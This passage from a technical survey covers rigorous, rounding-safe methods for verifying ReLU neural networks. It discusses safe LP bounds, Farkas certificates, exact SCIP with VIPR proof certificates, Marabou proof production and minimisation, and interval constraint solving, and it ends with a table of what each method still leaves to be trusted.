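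The same calculation can prove that a case contains no counterexample. On the right half, a counterexample must satisfy x − 2h ≥ 0.9 and h − x ≥ −0.5. Adding 0.999 times the second inequality to the first gives 0.001x − 1.001h ≥ 0.4005. But the left side is at most 0.001 anywhere in the box, so the right half contains no counterexample. A list of multipliers that produces a contradiction like this is a *Farkas certificate*. By Farkas' lemma, every infeasible linear program has one.

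### Unbounded variables and other failures

The method needs limits on the variables. If x in the example had no upper limit, the weight of −0.001 would make the bound minus infinity. Rounded multipliers leave small nonzero weights on many variables, so even a few missing limits can make the method useless. Neumaier and Shcherbina therefore restrict their guarantee that no solution will be lost to problems where all variables have proven limits "of reasonable size".

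Verification problems meet this condition because the inputs lie in a box and interval propagation gives a range for every other variable. However, loose ranges weaken the bound here too. An unwanted weight of −10⁻⁹ on a variable with an upper limit of 10,000 lowers the bound by 0.00001, and a thousand such variables lower it by 0.01, which may exceed the margin.

The limits also let the method catch errors that a solver's tolerances allow. In the earlier example of minimising 0.1 − 0.0000005x for x up to 1,000,000, Gurobi's optimality test could accept 0.1 as the answer. The safe bound includes the small weight multiplied by the whole range, so it equals the true minimum, −0.4.

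Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found two sign errors in the lower-bound formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina published in 2004 for constraints with both lower and upper limits. For a small portfolio problem with a minimum of −18,000, the published formulas gave −3,022.57, which is above the minimum and therefore not a valid lower bound. The corrected formulas gave −18,962.81. Guilbeau and colleagues noticed the mistake only because their own branch-and-bound program produced contradictory results, and they list more than thirty works that cite the 2004 paper without reporting the errors. They recommend computing the bound directly with an interval arithmetic library, which is simpler and gives tighter results.

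A safe bound also can't be higher than the minimum of the relaxation. If the bound is zero or below, the verifier must split the case again or solve the case's linear program exactly.

### Exact mixed-integer programming in SCIP

SCIP, the academic solver whose wrong decisions Hoen and Gleixner counted, now has a mode that does all this automatically. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes this mode, which solves MILPs without tolerances. The mode reads every coefficient as a fraction, so 0.9 becomes 9/10 instead of the nearest floating-point number. A trained network's stored weights are already fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so they also enter the problem exactly.

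Doing every calculation with fractions would be too slow, because their numerators and denominators can become very long. SCIP therefore solves each linear program in floating point and then turns the result into a safe bound. If the variables have suitable limits, it can use Neumaier and Shcherbina's method. An alternative, *project-and-shift*, doesn't need limits on every variable. It adjusts the approximate multipliers so that they satisfy the required equations exactly, using a point that the solver computes once, in exact arithmetic, at the start. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, which introduced this method, found it faster than solving a sequence of linear programs exactly.

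SCIP solves a linear program exactly if these methods fail. It also does so at some points where an exact answer is especially useful, such as when the floating-point bound is very close to the value needed to discard the case, or when all the integer variables are fixed. In a network problem, fixing these variables means fixing the on/off pattern.

Cutting planes, like bounds, must be protected against rounding errors. Cook, Dash and colleagues (2009), in *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts*, call a method of generating cuts safe if every feasible solution satisfies them in exact arithmetic. In an earlier example, rounding the right-hand side of 2p + q − 2r ≤ 1 to 0.9999999 could remove a real counterexample. Directed rounding would give 1 or slightly more, which may weaken the cut but loses no solutions. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024), in *Certified Constraint Propagation and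 Dual Proof Analysis*, use this approach when SCIP learns new constraints from cases it has already ruled out. They let the solver compute inexact multipliers for combining constraints and set any slightly negative ones to zero, since any combination with nonnegative multipliers is valid. Together with safely rounded tightening of the variables' ranges, these learned constraints reduced exact SCIP's running time by 23%.

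Exact solving still takes a lot of computing time. Hojny and colleagues compared three versions of SCIP on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of MILPs, with a two-hour time limit. They ran each problem with three random seeds, and the table counts each run separately. The reduced version uses floating point but lacks the features that the exact mode doesn't support.

| Version | Runs solved, of the 350 that at least one version solved | Average time on the 153 runs that all three solved | Average number of cases on those 153 runs |
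|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 seconds | 8,463 |
| Floating point, reduced | 235 | 223 seconds | 3,322 |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 118 seconds | 1,273 |

Hojny and colleagues estimate that exact solving is three to four times slower than floating-point solving with the same features, and about ten times slower than SCIP with its default settings. Much of the tenfold slowdown therefore comes from features that exact solving lacks, and later versions may reduce it.

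These are general MILPs from areas such as scheduling and logistics, and there appears to be no published test of exact SCIP on neural network verification. The slowdown could be smaller for verification. The exact mode examines more cases partly because it must close the gap between its bounds completely, which isn't necessary when a verifier only needs the sign of the minimum. But networks have many more nonzero coefficients per constraint than most MILPs, and long sums of fractions are slow to compute. In 2020, Jia and Rinard thought that the speed of exact solving for networks was "unlikely to be satisfactory".

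### Certificates in the VIPR format

An implementation of an exact algorithm can still contain bugs, and SCIP is too large for anyone to verify all of its code. SCIP can therefore write the steps of its proof to a file that a much simpler program checks. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) introduced the file format, VIPR. A VIPR certificate lists the original constraints, followed by new statements, each with a justification. The checker reads the statements in order and uses only three rules to verify them.

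- **Linear combination:** add up earlier statements with suitable multipliers. This covers the safe bounds above.
- **Rounding:** if a whole-number combination of integer variables is at least 0.1, it is at least 1.
- **Case distinction:** assume δ ≤ 0, then assume δ ≥ 1 instead. If both assumptions lead to the same statement, it holds without either of them. Cheung and colleagues call this *unsplitting*.

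The big-M encoding of the running example with c = 0.9 illustrates the rules. Let p, q and h be the outputs of the three ReLUs, so that f = 0.9 − p − 0.8q + 2h, and let δ be the first ReLU's on/off variable. The encoding contains p ≤ δ and p ≤ x + 1 − δ. For the second ReLU, it implies q ≤ 1 and 2q ≤ 1 − x.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumption in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ≤ 0 | Assumption | Line 1 |
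| 2 | f ≥ 0.1 | Combine line 1 with p ≤ δ, q ≤ 1 and h ≥ 0 | Line 1 |
| 3 | δ ≥ 1 | Assumption | Line 3 |
| 4 | f ≥ 0.2 | Combine line 3 with p ≤ x + 1 − δ, 2q ≤ 1 − x, h ≥ x − 0.5 and h ≥ 0 | Line 3 |
| 5 | f ≥ 0.1 | Unsplit lines 2 and 4 | None |

Rounding can replace the case distinction. A counterexample would have f ≤ 0, and combining this with p ≤ δ, q ≤ 1 and h ≥ 0 gives δ ≥ 0.1. Since δ is a whole number, δ ≥ 1. Line 4 then gives f ≥ 0.2, which contradicts f ≤ 0.

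The check doesn't depend on how the solver chose its splits, found its cuts or computed its multipliers. Constraints that SCIP derived with directed rounding must be repaired first, because their stated multipliers don't reproduce them exactly. Borst and colleagues describe a separate program that does this. According to Hojny and colleagues, writing and checking a certificate takes no longer than solving the problem.

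The standard checker is a C++ program that calculates with fractions. There is also a formally verified checker, whose developers proved it correct in a theorem prover. Neither checks SCIP's presolve, because the certificate starts from the simplified problem that presolve produces. A separate method can certify presolve, but only if all variables are 0 or 1 and all the data are whole numbers, which excludes neural networks. A user would therefore have to turn presolve off to get a complete proof, or else trust it.

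### Verifiers that produce proofs

Marabou was the first neural network verifier to produce proofs of this kind. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it records a tree that mirrors its search. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its on and off cases, and each leaf holds a Farkas certificate showing that its case contains no counterexample. The tree also stores *lemmas* about individual ReLUs. For example, if a pre-activation is at most 0, the ReLU's output is at most 0. Such steps don't follow from linear constraints alone, so the checker has a list of permitted rules for them.

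Marabou tightens thousands of ranges during a search, and storing a proof of each tightening would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. They update the lists whenever a limit changes, so the multipliers can always be used to derive the current limits from the original constraints and the splits.

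Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 properties of the 300-ReLU aircraft networks. Marabou reported proofs of 113, and recording them added 5.7% to its running time on average. However, they had switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs, so the slowdown relative to ordinary Marabou may be larger. Checking a proof usually took less time than finding it.

The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the check failed at 77 of them, affecting 16 of the 113 properties. Isac and colleagues passed these 77 cases to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, which showed within 20 seconds each that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right even where its multipliers were wrong. Combining the two solvers seems promising because the fast verifier handles nearly all the leaves and the slow one is needed for only a few small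 problems.

Proof size is a bigger obstacle than running time. A proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) gave Marabou 16 gigabytes of memory for each of the 180 aircraft properties, and the proof-producing version ran out of memory on 57 of them.

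They reduced proof size by deleting lemmas that the final contradictions don't use. They also looked for contradictions that still hold when a tightened range is replaced with the original, looser one. In one of their examples, a combination that should equal 0 is at most −2. Using the looser range raises this limit to −1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof no longer needs the lemma that tightened the range. The table gives averages for the version that tries to remove lemmas with many dependencies first. Proof size is the total number of leaves and lemmas.

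| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s | +8% |
| Control systems (65 to 198 ReLUs) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 14 s | 3 s | +20% |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 6 s | 1 s | +8% |

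Before the reduction, checking a CORA proof took longer on average than finding it (1,278 seconds). Deleting unused lemmas also reduced memory use. The simplest form of the method never ran out of memory on the aircraft networks and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107, although 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

These experiments used every competition benchmark on which proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well. They did not include VGGNet16 or the larger photograph classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN proves many properties. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof mode works with only some of Marabou's features. Users who want a checkable proof are therefore limited to much smaller networks for now.

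### Checking the checker

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker does much less arithmetic than the verifier and avoids division, so errors are less likely, but rounding could still make it accept a combination that isn't a contradiction.

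Exact arithmetic would remove this risk with little computation. Every floating-point multiplier is a fraction, so a checker can take the solver's rounded multipliers as they are and do the sum exactly. The check passes only if the contradiction survives. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the work for one certificate grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a verifier built around such checks, in which every tightened range, learned cut and discarded case comes with its own list of fractions, so the proof doesn't rely on the accuracy of the solver that finds them.

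Marabou's proof checker could itself contain programming errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore rewrites it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that developers can prove properties of the checker's code.

It is usually impractical to verify a whole neural network verifier in this way, but it may be feasible to verify part of one. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied the algorithm that the tool VERAPAK uses to divide the problem into pieces. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that a model of this algorithm always finishes and is structurally correct. The proof doesn't cover the interchangeable routines that then analyse each piece, so an error in one of them could still produce a false verdict.

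### Directed rounding and interval constraints

A verifier can also avoid linear programs and use interval arithmetic throughout. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, a solver that gives every variable an interval and rounds its ends outwards after each operation. JET adds the condition for a counterexample, f ≤ 0, to the network's equations and narrows the intervals by working from inputs to outputs and back.

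On the running example with c = 0.9, this procedure needs no splits.

1. At first p and q lie between 0 and 1, and h lies between 0 and 0.5. For f ≤ 0, p must be at least 0.9 + 2h − 0.8q, which is at least 0.1.
2. Since p = max(0, x), x is at least 0.1, which makes q zero.
3. Now p must be at least 0.9, so x is at least 0.9 and h is at least 0.4.
4. With h at least 0.4, p must be at least 1.7. But p is at most 1, so there is no counterexample.

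Outward rounding changes these numbers too little to affect a contradiction this large. When narrowing isn't enough, JET tests the midpoint of the input box as a possible counterexample and then splits the box in half along its widest input range. It stops splitting a box once all its sides are shorter than 10⁻⁶, and returns "unknown" if any such boxes remain. It would usually return "unknown" for a property with a minimum of exactly zero.

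Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine instances of SAT ReLU, the benchmark of encoded logic formulas with known answers. They allowed five minutes per instance and turned off the quick counterexample searches that many tools run first.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT (CPU and GPU) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET (CPU and GPU) | 2 | 0 | 7 |
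| PyRAT (CPU, directed rounding) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT (GPU) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN (CPU) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) | 0 | 1 | 8 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs. PyRAT made two errors on the GPU, where its software library can't control rounding, and none on the CPU. But the CPU version reached only one verdict in time, so it had little opportunity to make errors. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, although the test doesn't rule out programming mistakes. α,β-CROWN also made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used a MILP solver and searched for counterexamples first.

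JET returned only two verdicts, too few to show much. Both were counterexamples to small instances, so the test includes no proofs by JET. JET's simple intervals ignore the relationships between neurons, and splitting each weighted sum into operations on three variables makes the problem very large. For now, interval constraint solving is sound but works only on tiny networks.

### Checking a counterexample exactly

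Counterexamples can be checked without any of this. A checker converts each input coordinate to a fraction, checks that it lies within its permitted range, with no tolerance, and evaluates the network layer by layer in exact arithmetic. This is possible because a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. If the weights and inputs are floating-point numbers, every denominator is a power of two, and the length of the fractions grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

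Exact evaluation gives the correct sign of f(−1) in the earlier examples, where single precision gave 0. With c = 0.79999999, the exact value is −1/100,000,000, so x = −1 is a real counterexample to f ≥ 0. With c = 0.80000001, the exact value is positive, so the checker rejects x = −1 as a counterexample to f > 0.

Most inputs don't need exact arithmetic. Eifler and Gleixner speed up SCIP's checks by first computing each sum in floating point, together with a limit on its rounding error. They use fractions only if the error could change the result. The same approach works for a network, which needs exact evaluation only if zero lies within the error limit of the computed output.

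Solvers often return inputs that are slightly wrong but easy to repair. SCIP rounds the integer variables of an approximate solution to whole numbers, fixes them, and solves for the remaining variables exactly. In network verification, this finds an exact counterexample with the same on/off pattern if one exists. It also removes false counterexamples like the earlier one caused by δ = 0.00001, because rounding δ to 0 forces the ReLU's output to 0.

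An exact evaluation settles the matter only for the real-number network, not for the executed one.

### What each method leaves unchecked

All these methods check reasoning that starts from a list of constraints. Someone still has to check that the constraints describe the network.

| Method | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Safe bounds in an ordinary verifier | The translation of the network into constraints, the ReLU ranges l and u, the case splits, and the code for the bounds |
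| Exact SCIP without a certificate | The translation, the ranges, and all of SCIP's exact mode |
| Exact SCIP with a VIPR certificate | The translation, the ranges, presolve, and the checker |
| Marabou with a proof | The translation, the preprocessing that Marabou does before it starts recording, and the checker |
| Interval constraint solving | The translation and the whole solver |
| Exact evaluation of a counterexample | The program that reads the network and the input set, and the exact arithmetic |

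Wrong ranges are especially dangerous because they become constraints in the encoding. In the running example with c = 0.75, f* = −0.05. Suppose a faulty calculation gives the second ReLU an upper limit of 0.9 instead of 1. The encoding then requires q ≤ 0.9, which excludes every x below −0.9, and the minimum of the encoded problem is 0.03. An exact solver would report 0.03 and a verified checker would correctly accept its certificate, even though the property is false.

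Outward rounding is enough when calculating these ranges, because the encoding is correct for any l that is too low and any u that is too high. Jia and Rinard conclude that this calculation must also be exact, which is stricter than necessary, but the weights and biases in the constraints must be exact. A proof can also include the ranges as statements to check, as Marabou does with lemmas for the ranges it tightens during the search.

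The translation is harder to remove from the list. Marabou's checker confirms that the proof starts from the same constraints as the query, but if the program that built the query misread the network file, both will contain the same mistake. A second, independently written translator would catch many such errors. It could be short, because it only has to write down each layer's weights and each ReLU's constraints.
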